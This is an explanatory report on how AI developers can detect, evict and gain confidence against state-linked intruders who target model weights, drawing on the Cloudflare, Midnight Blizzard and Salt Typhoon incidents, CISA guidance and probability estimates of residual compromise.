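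Hackers may also steal access to a model just to use the model or sell the access. Greig reports that Google's investigators found cases where this use cost the victim more than $100,000 in a day. As in the Mythos Preview case, someone who uses a stolen key has not necessarily reached the weights, so the team should first check what the key gave access to.

### Identifying a stolen copy

A developer that hides a watermark in its model's weights may be able to recognise the model later. Brown and colleagues altered selected numbers in one layer to encode a 128-bit message recording when and where that copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They could still recover the whole message after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens.

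This is promising evidence that a watermark can survive light retraining, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Their own compression method is also much harsher than light retraining, since it discards most of the detail in the weights and then retrains the model on up to a billion tokens. Until someone tests a watermark under those conditions, a developer cannot count on finding it in a copy that a thief has compressed.

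The developer also needs the suspect weights to read this kind of mark. If a thief offers the model only through an interface, the developer can compare its answers with those of the original, but similar answers may come from distillation. Outsiders may never get to examine a model that a state runs on a closed network, so the absence of a known copy is very weak evidence that no theft took place.

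Watermarks are most useful to an investigation when each data centre has a different one and the developer changes them regularly. If a marked copy later appears, the team can use its watermark to work out which site's records to search and for which dates, even if the original investigation found no sign of copying. The developer has to keep the list of watermarks off the systems that hold the weights, because an intruder there could steal both.

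## Planning and carrying out the eviction

After finding an intruder, a developer can watch them until it knows every route they use, or cut off their access at once. Watching gives the intruder more time to reach the weights, but cutting off access early warns them while they may still have routes the developer has not found.

### The case for watching first

US agencies tend to favour watching a long-established intruder before evicting it. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by CISA, NSA and FBI, covers groups whose activity overlaps with what security firms call Salt Typhoon. Because these groups often keep several ways into a network, the agencies suggest that defenders, where possible, learn the full extent of the access before removing all of it at once. A partial response may alert the intruders, who may then hide more carefully in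 other networks they have entered, which can hamper investigations there. When the NSA announced the advisory, it told organisations to fully understand the intruders' access before responding in any visible way.

Extra time can help the team find all of an intruder's routes into a network. Suppose there are six routes, and the team has an 80 per cent chance of having found each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that the team has found all six is only 26 per cent (0.8⁶). If two more weeks of watching raise the chance for each route to 95 per cent, the probability of having found all six rises to 74 per cent.

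The agencies based their advice on investigations in several countries up to July 2025 (CISA, 2025). But much of it concerns telecoms companies, where intruders collect traffic for as long as they have access, so watching them for an extra week means losing roughly one more week of traffic. In that week, an intruder stealing weights can go from having nothing useful to having a complete copy. The advice therefore suits an AI developer's office network better than its weight storage.

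### The case for cutting access at once

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that uses a language model to automate an intrusion. Some of these intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", according to the alert as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The tool also lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used it to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. If a team finds such an intruder in the evening and waits until morning to decide what to do, the intruder has several times as long as some of these intrusions took to gain privileged access.

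Three hours is the time taken to gain privileged access in fast cases, not typical ones, and it excludes the time needed to find and copy a model. It is also unclear how well the figure applies to careful spies. US officials suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX against government systems, but Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* reports that the FBI's alert did not connect the tool to those breaches. Microsoft has separately reported a China-aligned group using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

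The timing of an eviction should depend more on the age of the intrusion than on the general speed of attackers. An intruder who arrived this morning probably has few routes in and can add more every hour, so cutting them off immediately gives the best chance of a clean eviction. An intruder who has been inside for a year gains much less from another week, and probably has reserve routes that an early cut would miss. According to Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese report on the FBI's ARTEX alert, the FBI wants victims to save logs and other evidence before they revoke credentials, but not to let this delay urgent containment.

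### How long a developer can afford to watch

A developer with a reliable limit on outbound traffic can estimate how long it has before the intruder could complete a copy:

time left = (smallest useful copy − unexplained data already sent) ÷ outbound limit

Suppose the limit is 1 megabit a second and 60 gigabytes of unexplained data have already left. If the smallest useful copy is 144 gigabytes, as in the earlier compression example, the developer has just under eight days. If a model compressed to 73 gigabytes would still be useful to the intruder, the developer has 29 hours. It is safer to plan around the shorter estimate.

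A developer can also partly avoid the choice by cutting off access to the weights while continuing to watch the rest of the network. The intruder may notice, even if the developer tells staff that the change is routine maintenance. CISA, the NSA and the FBI report that intruders have used their victims' own monitoring tools to follow changes to routers. The team therefore has to be ready to cut off all of the intruder's access before it changes anything on the weight storage.

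The team should also agree in advance which events will end the monitoring. Obvious examples are an unexplained read of a checkpoint and any sign that the intruder is deleting logs or setting up new routes faster than analysts can find them. Otherwise, the team can keep delaying the eviction because each day of monitoring reveals something new.

### Cloudflare: cutting first and rebuilding afterwards

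Cloudflare, a US company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, cut off an intruder's access at once in November 2023 and then replaced far more than it knew the intruder had touched. A month earlier, hackers had stolen Cloudflare credentials from its login provider, Okta. Cloudflare replaced most of the thousands of affected credentials but missed one access token and three accounts used by programs, because staff wrongly believed they were unused. The intruder, who Cloudflare believes worked for a state, used them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and source code.

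*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gives the time of each step in an eviction. An automatic alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled a stolen account 35 minutes later, and 48 minutes after that disabled an account the intruder had created as a backup. But the intruder had installed Sliver, a remote-control program, the day before the alert. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 on 24 November, 18 hours after the team disabled the first account. The team removed Sliver about an hour later.

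Those 18 hours did little damage because other controls kept the intruder out of the rest of the network. At an AI developer, an intruder who had access to the weights could send out the 144-gigabyte copy in the same time over an 18-megabit-per-second connection. A developer that disables accounts one at a time should therefore close the route from the weights to the outside before it starts.

From 27 November to 5 January, a large part of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on the clean-up. They replaced more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder, and reimaged and restarted every machine in the company's global network. The intruder had failed to reach a server in a new data centre in São Paulo, but Cloudflare still sent the equipment there back to its manufacturers. They found no sign of intrusion, and Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.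 The intruder had also gathered 76 code repositories on the compromised server. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the intruder had taken them out of the network, so it treated them as stolen and replaced the secrets inside them.

This was much more than the logs showed to be necessary, but the company did it in case the logs were incomplete. Rebuilding a machine removes the ordinary software implants on it whether or not anyone has found them, which weakens the case for watching the intruder first. Suppose that, in the example with six routes, a full rebuild and replacement of credentials would close five of them. The team then has to find only the sixth, and its chance of a complete eviction is 80 per cent without any more watching. This calculation holds only if the rebuild leaves nothing out, and Cloudflare's experience with the Okta credentials shows how easily something can be missed.

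Cloudflare kept its customers' service running throughout. An AI developer could similarly keep its models available by rebuilding its inference servers in batches, but avoiding interruption is harder during a training run, which uses the whole cluster for one job.

### Planning where the intruder cannot read

An intruder who reads the eviction plan can prepare a way back in. At Cloudflare, the intruder opened tickets about replacing secrets and about the company's response to the theft at Okta. CISA, the NSA and the FBI warn that Chinese groups break into mail servers and administrators' devices to watch for signs of detection. CISA told agencies affected by the SolarWinds campaign not to use any compromised system to discuss the eviction or store documents about it.

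The planning group needs new laptops and accounts with an outside provider, and neither should depend on the company's login system. Executives and lawyers need them too, because CISA wants senior leaders in the planning sessions from the start. An AI developer also has to keep the plan away from its own AI assistants, because an assistant that can search company documents may reveal the plan to anyone who controls an employee's account.

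A team that has never evicted a state-linked group can use CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, a free web application, to prepare a first draft of its eviction plan. The team enters the techniques it has seen the intruder use, and the tool returns matching countermeasures from a database of more than 100. Each entry describes the countermeasure's intended effect, the preparation it requires and its risks. According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide*, some ready-made plans are aimed at particular groups, such as Volt Typhoon. Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said when the agency released the tool in July 2025 that organisations had struggled to choose the right steps and put them in the right order, MeriTalk reported.

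The tool adds a few general measures by default but otherwise covers only the techniques that the team enters, so the plan may not address a foothold that nobody has found. CISA built it around techniques used against ordinary company networks, so a developer would have to add its own steps for training jobs and checkpoints. The tool does not save what users enter, and its code is public, so a cautious team can run a copy on a clean machine. A team can also rehearse by pasting in a published report on another intrusion and practising with the resulting plan.

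### Protecting the weights and freezing changes

The team protects the weights before it does anything the intruder is likely to notice. It reduces the number of machines that can read them, lowers the outbound limit as far as customers' traffic allows, and copies the important checkpoints to storage that it then disconnects. It makes these copies because an intruder who is about to lose access may destroy weights they can no longer steal. CISA describes eviction as an effort to prevent both re-entry and retaliation.

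The next step is a freeze, during which engineers stop publishing code, creating accounts and changing machine configurations. Without the freeze, the eviction would miss any key created after the team finished its inventory, like the researcher's forgotten agent token in the earlier example. The freeze also makes the intruder easier to see, because any new account or program that appears during it needs an explanation. A long freeze would attract attention, but a day or two is usually enough, and an upcoming product release is a believable reason for it.

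### Closing the outside connections

In its SolarWinds guidance, CISA tells victims to start the eviction by disconnecting the whole network from the internet, and warns leaders to expect three to five days offline. This cuts all the intruder's command channels at once, including any the team has not found. CISA allows a smaller disconnection if an organisation can identify every compromised machine and account that connects to the internet and take them all offline. Few victims can be sure they have found them all when the intruder has been using ordinary accounts.

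Data can leave a network without passing through its internet firewall. CISA, the NSA and the FBI found intruders sending stolen data through the direct links between telecoms networks and tunnels on compromised routers. AI developers have similar private links to cloud providers, partners and other data centres, and each needs someone on hand to close it during the eviction.

Disconnecting the office does not keep the intruder out of cloud accounts, because they can log in to the provider from anywhere. The developer also has to set a rule in the cloud control plane that rejects every request except those from the team's clean laptops, and check that no other administrator can remove the rule. Disconnecting the office also misses staff laptops that are at home. CISA suggests admitting returning machines only to a small quarantined network until they have received all the changes.

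### Disabling implants and replacing credentials

Once the connections are closed, the team copies the memory of the affected machines and then disables the known implants. It disables them on all machines in one operation, because some implants restart themselves and others may react when an implant on another machine stops running. CISA schedules this work during the double reset of the Kerberos password.

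CISA leaves the general replacement of passwords and keys until after machines are rebuilt. This keeps implants on the old machines from capturing the new credentials, but some stolen credentials stay valid for days, which is tolerable on a disconnected network but dangerous in a cloud account. A developer can avoid both problems by disabling all the old credentials at once and creating new ones only when clean machines are ready for them, as in the earlier example of the stolen pipeline token.

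The team has to issue new credentials in the order in which systems depend on one another. It starts with the login system's keys, which are used to verify everyone else's identity, and then creates the administrators' accounts. Next, it issues credentials for the secrets store and the cloud accounts. The build system, the job scheduler and other programs can then collect their credentials from the store, and ordinary staff get theirs last.

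Replacing everything without checking what depends on it can stop an organisation from working. In November 2026 the US Department of Agriculture found a security incident and reset every database password. According to an internal e-mail seen by the news site Nextgov, staff then had to reset all the applications too, "causing outages". Employees could not open the systems that track farm loans and aid, and some had trouble connecting remotely. According to Hindustan Times' *US agriculture department hit by cyber breach*, the problems began by Monday, and a notice on Thursday warned that they might continue all week. Cybernews' *USDA outage affects farmer payments, “security incident” to blame* notes that the department had not confirmed the cause.

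This doesn't show whether the department planned badly or had no time to plan. The failure is a common one, because programs usually keep a copy of the database password in their settings, and changing it in the database disconnects each program until someone updates its copy. A team with an inventory of where the copies are can update the programs in groups and restart the most important ones first. If a storage key were changed, a training run would fail in the same way when it next tried to save a checkpoint, unless someone had given its job the new key.

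### Rebuilding and reconnecting

Under CISA's rule, the team reimages any computer the intruder altered, but may not need to reimage one where the intruder only read data and left no sign of a change. That exception is reasonable for an office laptop, but, as with exposed gateways, the developer should rebuild every machine that can reach the weights.

The team should build the images for reinstalling machines before the eviction, on a separate machine that the intruder can't reach. It should use source code and packages it has checked, and include the latest patches. Images built on the company's usual build system may contain an implant, which the team would then copy onto thousands of machines.

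CISA has the team confirm before reconnecting that it has completed every task on every system, and keep any machine with unfinished tasks off the network. Senior leaders then decide whether they are confident enough to reconnect. Discoveries during the eviction can add tasks, so the reconnection date should stay flexible.

A developer has good reason to reconnect its systems in stages, although CISA's guidance treats reconnection as one step. The developer can start with office systems that have no path to the weights, then spend a day or two watching for failed logins and attempts to contact the intruder's old addresses. If any appear, the team only has to disconnect and search those systems. The training cluster and weight storage return last, with fewer outside connections than before. CISA expects work on administrators' accounts to continue for another 60 days.

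The sequence as a whole suits an AI developer well, even though CISA wrote it for agencies that used Windows domains and Microsoft's cloud and faced one Russian group. The timing is less suitable, because CISA gave agencies up to 90 days from discovering the intruder's activity to complete the work. That deadline assumes that the intruder is a patient spy and that there is no single file whose loss would be irreversible.

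### A timetable for a developer in the middle of a training run

Suppose a developer is 60 days into training a new model on a cluster that costs $1 million a day. The developer's logs show that an intruder entered the office network 40 days ago and reached the cluster 12 days ago. The unexplained traffic is too small to have included a copy of the model. The developer has prepared enough clean inference servers to handle a fifth of its customers' requests. The times below are assumptions, but the five days offline match the upper end of CISA's estimate.

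| Time | What the team does | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The week before | Copies checkpoints to disconnected storage, and prepares images, laptops and clean inference servers | Code changes, in the last two days | Everything else |
| Hour 0 | Closes all outside connections and moves priority customers to the clean servers | Remote work, build pipelines, AI agents and four-fifths of customer service | Training, on the isolated cluster |
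| Hours 1 to 12 | Copies memory, disables known implants and all old credentials | All staff logins | Training, with a temporary key that works only inside the cluster |
| Hours 12 to 48 | Rebuilds the login system and store of secrets, and issues administrators' credentials | Other staff logins | Training |
| Days 3 to 5 | Rebuilds the build system and the cluster, starting with its firmware | Training | The clean inference servers |
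| Day 6 | Reconnects the office network and restarts training on the still isolated cluster | Most customer service | Staff work and training |
| Days 7 to 14 | Rebuilds the other inference servers in batches and reconnects the remaining systems | Less each day | Full service by the end |

The clean inference servers are the one exception to the disconnection. They need their own login system and a private copy of the finished weights that the team has checked against a signed hash. They must have no connection to the old network, or the intruder could use them as a way out.

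Training can continue for two days on a cluster that an intruder has reached if the cluster is fully isolated, because an implant there can neither send the weights out nor receive commands. The implant could still damage the run, so the team copies the checkpoints first. If the developer later rejects the checkpoints from those two days, it has wasted $2 million of computing, but on machines that would otherwise have stood idle. If the developer has any doubt about the isolation, for example because it cannot account for every management controller, it should stop the run at hour 0.

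When training restarts, the developer has three checkpoints to choose from.

| Checkpoint | Training to repeat | Cost | What must be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest, from day 62 | None | None | The intruder changed nothing that affected the run while they could reach the cluster |
| Day 48, just before the intruder reached the cluster | 14 days | $14 million | The logs give the right date for this, and nobody altered the code or data earlier |
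| Day 20, just before the intruder entered the network | 42 days | $42 million | The logs give the right date of entry |

Restarting from the latest checkpoint is defensible if the developer's signed records of the run match the copies it kept out of the intruder's reach. Without such records, the checkpoint from day 48 is a sensible default. Using it would delay the model by 17 days, with three days for rebuilding and 14 for repeated training. The checkpoint from day 20 is worth the longer delay if the intruder had access to the build system or the training data before reaching the cluster.

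Whichever checkpoint the developer chooses, it has to restart training with verified code and data, because training on altered data would compromise even a clean checkpoint. It should also keep the rejected checkpoints in isolated storage. Investigators may later find that the latest one was sound, or need it to work out what the intruder changed.

### Outside help and the duty to report

Few developers will have staff who have evicted a sophisticated intruder. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* advises executives without the necessary experts to consult firms that have this experience. Cloudflare brought in CrowdStrike three days after the first alert. A developer should sign a contract with such a firm in advance, since negotiating terms and granting access during an intrusion takes time. It also needs a named contact at each cloud provider for the machines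 it cannot rebuild itself.

In the United States, the FBI leads the government's investigation of significant cyber incidents and looks for other victims of the same group, so an early call is useful even to a developer that wants no technical help. The FBI may know about backup ways into networks that the group used elsewhere, and it can warn the developer if an abrupt eviction would disrupt another investigation. CISA can offer technical advice but may have fewer staff available than it once did. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in late 2026 that job cuts had weakened the agency and that it had gone nearly two years without a Senate-confirmed leader, according to Gulf News.

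RAND has proposed more regular arrangements. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They outline three possible systems for AI: standards imposed by law, approval for developers that sell to the government, and a certification scheme run by the industry. All three would require developers to report incidents. Only the system imposed by law explicitly aims to protect against attacks by states, and it would also burden companies the most.

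Their fourth option is voluntary cooperation, in which the government would share intelligence with developers and give them more access to its penetration testers and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues rate the security it would achieve as low, because each company could choose how much to do. But during an eviction, shared intelligence about the intruder's habits could be more valuable than any standard, because it would help the eviction team find routes it has missed. Testing and vetting are more useful before an intrusion or after the rebuild.

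Reporting duties can conflict with secrecy. CISA, NSA and FBI recommend careful timing, but only within the limits of the laws on incident response and breach notification. A notice to thousands of customers will almost certainly alert the intruder, though a confidential report to a regulator need not. A developer that has a week to notify its customers can watch the intruder in secret for at most a week. A developer that operates in California, New York and the European Union therefore needs to find out beforehand which incidents it must report in each place, to whom and how quickly, and whether the reporting period starts at the first suspicion or at confirmation. It should also check whether it must report an intrusion when nobody can show that the weights were taken out of the network.

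Some organizations need to be told about the intrusion whether or not the law requires it. Partners that hold copies of the weights have to search their own systems, and companies that the intruder could reach with stolen keys have to revoke those keys. Cloudflare published the IP addresses and file details from its case so that other companies affected by the theft at Okta could check their logs for the same intruder.

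## How confident an organisation can be that the intruder is gone

Once its systems are back online, a developer usually searches them again for the intruder. If it finds nothing, either the intruder has gone or the search missed them. The result is more reassuring if the intruder was unlikely to have kept any access and the search was likely to find whatever access remained.

### What a clean search proves

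Let p be the probability, before the search, that the intruder still has a working way in. Let d be the probability that the search would find it if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the intruder remains is:

p(1−d) ÷ (p(1−d) + 1−p)

Suppose the eviction had an even chance of being complete (p = 0.5) and the search finds a remaining intruder 80 per cent of the time (d = 0.8). The chance that an intruder remains after a clean search is then 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 per cent. Of 100 developers in this position, 50 still have an intruder, and the search finds 40 of these. The other 60 developers get a clean result, but 10 of them still have an intruder.

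A second, independent search that also finds nothing starts from 17 per cent and lowers the figure to about 4 per cent.

The probability that the intruder remains before the final search matters as much as the search itself. In the earlier example of an intruder with six routes, the team had a 26 per cent chance of having found them all after a short watch and a 74 per cent chance after a longer one. If the team can close only the routes it has found, the chance that the intruder remains after a clean search with d = 0.8 is 36 per cent with the shorter watch and 7 per cent with the longer one, even though the reports of the final search could be identical.

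### Why repeating a search stops helping

The fall to 4 per cent assumes that the second search is just as likely to find an intruder that the first one missed. This is rarely true if the team runs the same tool twice, because an implant that evades the tool once will probably evade it again.

Suppose an intruder is equally likely to be hiding in any of five places, and the team never examines one of them, such as the firmware of its network cards. Each search of any of the other four finds an intruder hiding there 80 per cent of the time.

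| Clean searches | Chance the intruder remains if the team examines every place | Chance if it never examines one place in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 17% |

In the last column the figure cannot fall below about 17 per cent, however often the team searches the other four places. If u is the chance that a remaining intruder is somewhere the team never looks, the floor is:

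pu ÷ (pu + 1−p)

The floor depends on where the intruder is likely to be, so counting systems can be misleading. State-linked groups hide in places that defenders rarely inspect. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a remaining intruder is in the unexamined fifth of systems, the floor rises to 33 per cent.

A new kind of evidence is therefore more useful than another scan. After three clean searches in the example, a fourth would lower the figure only from 17.1 to 16.8 per cent. A first examination of the network cards would lower it to about 10 per cent, even with only a 50 per cent chance of finding an implant. A team that has searched its servers twice should spend its next week on firmware, the cloud control plane or traffic it records outside the suspect machines.

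### Measuring detection with planted tests

Most teams have to guess d, and they may guess too high, since defenders rarely detect CISA's testers. A developer can measure d by having a separate group plant harmless test implants before a search and counting how many the searchers find. The implants could include an extra secret on a cloud application, an unapproved job on the training cluster and a program on a firewall that contacts an address the group owns. None of them should give anyone real access. The group needs to keep its list of implants offline and remove them all afterwards.

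If the searchers find 16 of 20 test implants, the best estimate of d is 80 per cent, but because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. With p = 0.5, the chance that an intruder remains after a clean search is then between 6 and 31 per cent. Even if the searchers find all 20, the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent.

The average can also hide a weak spot. In this invented result, the last column is the team's estimate of where a state-linked intruder would be.

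| Hiding place | Planted | Found | Chance that the intruder is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers and servers | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Cloud accounts and cluster jobs | 6 | 5 | 30% |
| Network devices and firmware | 4 | 1 | 50% |

The searchers found 80 per cent of the test implants, but weighting each row by the last column gives a detection probability, d, of only about 58 per cent. At that d, the chance that an intruder remains after a search that finds nothing is 30 per cent, rather than the 17 per cent implied by a d of 80 per cent.

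Tests with planted implants usually overstate d. Testers can plant implants only in places they have thought of, so the tests don't cover hiding places that neither they nor the searchers know about. Planted implants also leave fresh traces, whereas a real intruder's may have disappeared with old logs. Unlike some of the Cisco implants, a harmless test implant doesn't falsify the device's records or delete itself when someone looks for it. Searchers may also work harder than usual if they know that a test is under way. A good result is therefore better treated as an upper limit on d, though a poor one is still good evidence that the search is weak.

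### Midnight Blizzard's return to Microsoft

No search of a network can find a password that the intruder has recorded elsewhere. Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds campaign, showed this at Microsoft in 2024. In late November 2023, it got into an old test account by password spraying, which means trying likely passwords on many accounts. It used that account's permissions to read some of the company's e-mail, including that of senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January. A week later, Microsoft (2024) announced that there was no evidence of access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

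On 8 March, Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen e-mails to gain, or try to gain, access to other systems. The group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. In February it had increased some of its password spraying as much as tenfold from January. Microsoft still had no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts were compromised, but the update did not repeat the assurance about AI systems.

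Microsoft's January statement may have been accurate at the time, since the company wrote in March that it had seen the new activity "in recent weeks". But finding "no evidence" in one week of investigation was a weak basis for predicting what the group could do next. Eight weeks after detection, Microsoft was still finding secrets in the stolen e-mails and warning the customers who had sent them.

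Some of these e-mails came from US government agencies. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024) ordered agencies to act immediately on any credential they knew or suspected was compromised, and to review the account's activity for misuse. By 30 April, they had to identify the full content of their correspondence with the compromised accounts. Agencies that found compromised credentials had to report weekly until the work was complete.

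An AI developer probably has similar secrets in its e-mail, chat and support tickets, because engineers in a hurry paste keys into messages. After an intrusion, it should assume that the intruder copied every message they could read, then search those messages for secrets and replace any it finds. If the intruder later tries a cancelled key or goes back to guessing passwords, they may have lost their better ways in, so further attempts do not prove that the eviction failed.

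### The dispute over Salt Typhoon

Companies and officials have disagreed for two years over whether Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into at least nine US telecoms companies, is still in their networks. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that on 3 December 2024, about six months into the investigation, officials confirmed that the group still had access. They said they did not know how far that access extended and could not say when the group would be fully removed.

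By the end of that month, AT&T and Verizon had declared their networks secure. AT&T said, "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time". Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this. Cybersecurity Dive reported both as evictions, but AT&T was describing a search that found nothing and Verizon was describing containment, neither of which means that every route into the network had been removed.

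There were reasons to think that a search would miss a lot. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said that the group erased logs and that many of the companies had not kept adequate ones. Repeating the search would not recover the missing records. If their absence reduced d to 30 per cent, a clean search would lower the chance that an intruder remained from 50 per cent to only 41 per cent.

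In May 2025, Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the truth was "somewhere in the middle". He believed the telecom companies had largely contained Salt Typhoon, but he was still waiting for them to confirm that it was gone, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). The companies were still checking whether the group had set up other ways in. In a later interview, for CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, he called the hackers "dormant" in the networks. If so, both sides could be right, because a dormant intruder produces no activity for AT&T to detect.

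Security experts had other doubts. CyberScoop's *A house full of open windows* reported that searching even one telecoms network properly would probably mean examining tens of thousands of devices. Silas Cutler, a researcher at the security firm Censys, had not seen enough specific indicators to hunt for the group reliably. The article also pointed out that the companies' statements covered a single moment, and that the group could return through another flaw.

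An outside review might have settled part of the argument. AT&T and Verizon both hired Mandiant to assess their networks, and in June 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the companies for evidence to support their claims. Both confirmed that the assessments existed but would not release them. The next month she asked Mandiant for the assessments and a list of recommendations that the companies had not fully carried out (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). According to the committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, she had received neither by February 2026, apparently because the companies had told Mandiant not to cooperate.

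The refusal to share the assessment is not evidence that the group is still there. Such an assessment would describe a network's weaknesses, which is a good reason not to publish it but a weaker one for withholding it from a Senate committee. However, without knowing what Mandiant examined, outsiders cannot estimate how likely it was to find the group, so its confirmation gives them little assurance that the group is gone.

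Officials with access to secret intelligence have also disagreed. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he believed the hackers were "still inside", but that agencies had given him conflicting assessments. Some had seen no recent evidence of data leaving the networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). In February 2026 another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, called the threat from Salt Typhoon "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). He was talking about the group's wider campaign, so his remark does not show that the group is in any particular network.

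The public record up to November 2026 does not establish whether Salt Typhoon has gone. In November 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission withdrew rules that would have required telecoms companies to verify their security plans every year. In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed voluntary standards with independent certification, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*. A report commissioned by CISA in 2022 warned that international connections could give attackers "trusted" access to US networks, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* (November 2026). An evicted group might be able to return that way.

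AI developers have some advantages over telecoms companies. Axios' *The long, complex road to securing U.S. telcos* (2024) notes that some telephone systems are nearly 50 years old and that years of acquisitions have left the companies with access points that are hard to find and patch. A developer's network is newer and usually smaller, so a search can cover more of it. But a developer would have the same commercial reasons as a telecoms company to announce success early and keep its assessment private.

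### Criteria for closing an incident

A developer will never be certain that the intruder has gone, so it cannot wait for certainty before closing the incident. During the investigation, it can agree on the conditions for closing, before anyone is under pressure to announce good news.

| Condition | What the developer should have | What should keep the incident open |
|---|---|---|
| The team has explained and removed every known route | A record of how the intruder got each one and when the team closed it | A stolen key or account that nobody can explain |
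| The team has listed the gaps in its coverage | The systems, dates and types of evidence that it could not examine | A gap near the weights that the team could still close |
| Heightened monitoring has run for a stated period | An end date, and planted tests showing that the alerts work | Any new trace of the intruder |
| An outsider has reviewed the work | A reviewer with access to the original evidence and a free choice of what to examine | Important recommendations that the developer has not carried out |
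| Someone has accepted the remaining risk in writing | A range of probabilities, the reasons for it and an executive's signature | No executive willing to sign |

Sometimes the team never works out what route the intruder took, as with the signing key that Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft. The developer can then close the incident only by replacing everything the unknown route could have exposed and recording the doubt as part of the remaining risk.

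The monitoring period should depend on how often the intruder is likely to connect. Suppose the intruder connects at random, once every 90 days on average, and monitoring detects half of these connections. The chance of detecting nothing would be 61 per cent over 90 days, 13 per cent over a year and 5 per cent over 18 months. Ninety days is therefore far too short for an intruder this patient, and even a year may be too short for a group as quiet as Volt Typhoon.

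Watching for an intruder's old internet addresses is not enough during this period. After the FBI cut off Volt Typhoon's access to a network of hacked routers in the winter of 2023–24, Leatherman reported a significant decrease in the group's activity. But researchers at the US telecoms company Lumen later found that the group had been using another covert network for about three years. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that the group could build a new chain of hacked devices in less than two minutes and that its sessions lasted about four hours on average. By the time defenders block such an address, the group may have stopped using it. Alerts for attempts to use cancelled credentials and for unusual reads of the weights work whatever address the intruder connects from.

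CISA's directive on the stolen Microsoft e-mails stays in effect until CISA finds that agencies have completed every required action, or ends it in another way. This rule helps ensure that people finish their tasks, but a developer also needs to record how likely it is that those tasks were enough to remove the intruder. A useful statement of remaining risk might put the chance that the intruder still has access at 5 to 15 per cent, mostly because nobody could inspect the firmware of rented servers. It should also specify what would reopen the incident, such as a new report on the same group's methods.

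### Whether only a full rebuild justifies confidence

Some defenders would distrust any search and rebuild everything, because a rebuild also removes implants that nobody has found. Suppose again that there is an even chance that the intruder remains. A rebuild that would remove them 80 per cent of the time lowers that chance to 10 per cent. A search that would find them 80 per cent of the time lowers it to 17 per cent if it finds nothing. If the team rebuilds first, then runs the same search and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

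This last step works only if the search covers what the rebuild left alone. If an organisation reinstalls every operating system and then scans only those systems, the figure stays at about 10 per cent, because any remaining access is probably somewhere else, perhaps in firmware that nobody rewrote or in a secret that the intruder copied and nobody replaced. A rebuild also does not remove an employee who works for the intruder and gets a new account along with everyone else.

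Suppliers are another gap, since a company cannot rebuild machines that belong to someone else. Even the US government has found it hard to cut ties with outside companies. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms companies still had equipment and network connections in the United States years after regulators tried to remove them, according to SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns*. The investigators did not allege that the companies' employees took part in Salt Typhoon's campaign. An AI developer has equivalent gaps at cloud providers, contractors and partners that hold copies of the weights.

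Whether a rebuild is worth its cost depends on the system. Suppose a search has found nothing but leaves a 17 per cent chance that the intruder remains. Suppose also that a remaining intruder would have a 30 per cent chance of stealing the next model, and that the theft would cost the developer $2 billion. A rebuild that removes the intruder four times out of five would reduce the expected loss by about $80 million (0.17 × 0.8 × 0.3 × $2 billion), so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. For an office network from which the intruder would have only a 3 per cent chance of reaching the model, the reduction is about $8 million, and further searching may be a better use of the money.

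These figures are invented, and a developer's own loss excludes the harm to others if a hostile state gets the model. Including that harm would justify rebuilding more systems, but the calculation still supports starting with the machines that hold the weights and those that can grant access to them. A developer about to train a new model can also put it on a new cluster with its own login system, build machines and administrators' laptops, and never connect that cluster to the old network. An intruder who survived in the old network would then have to break in again to reach the new weights.
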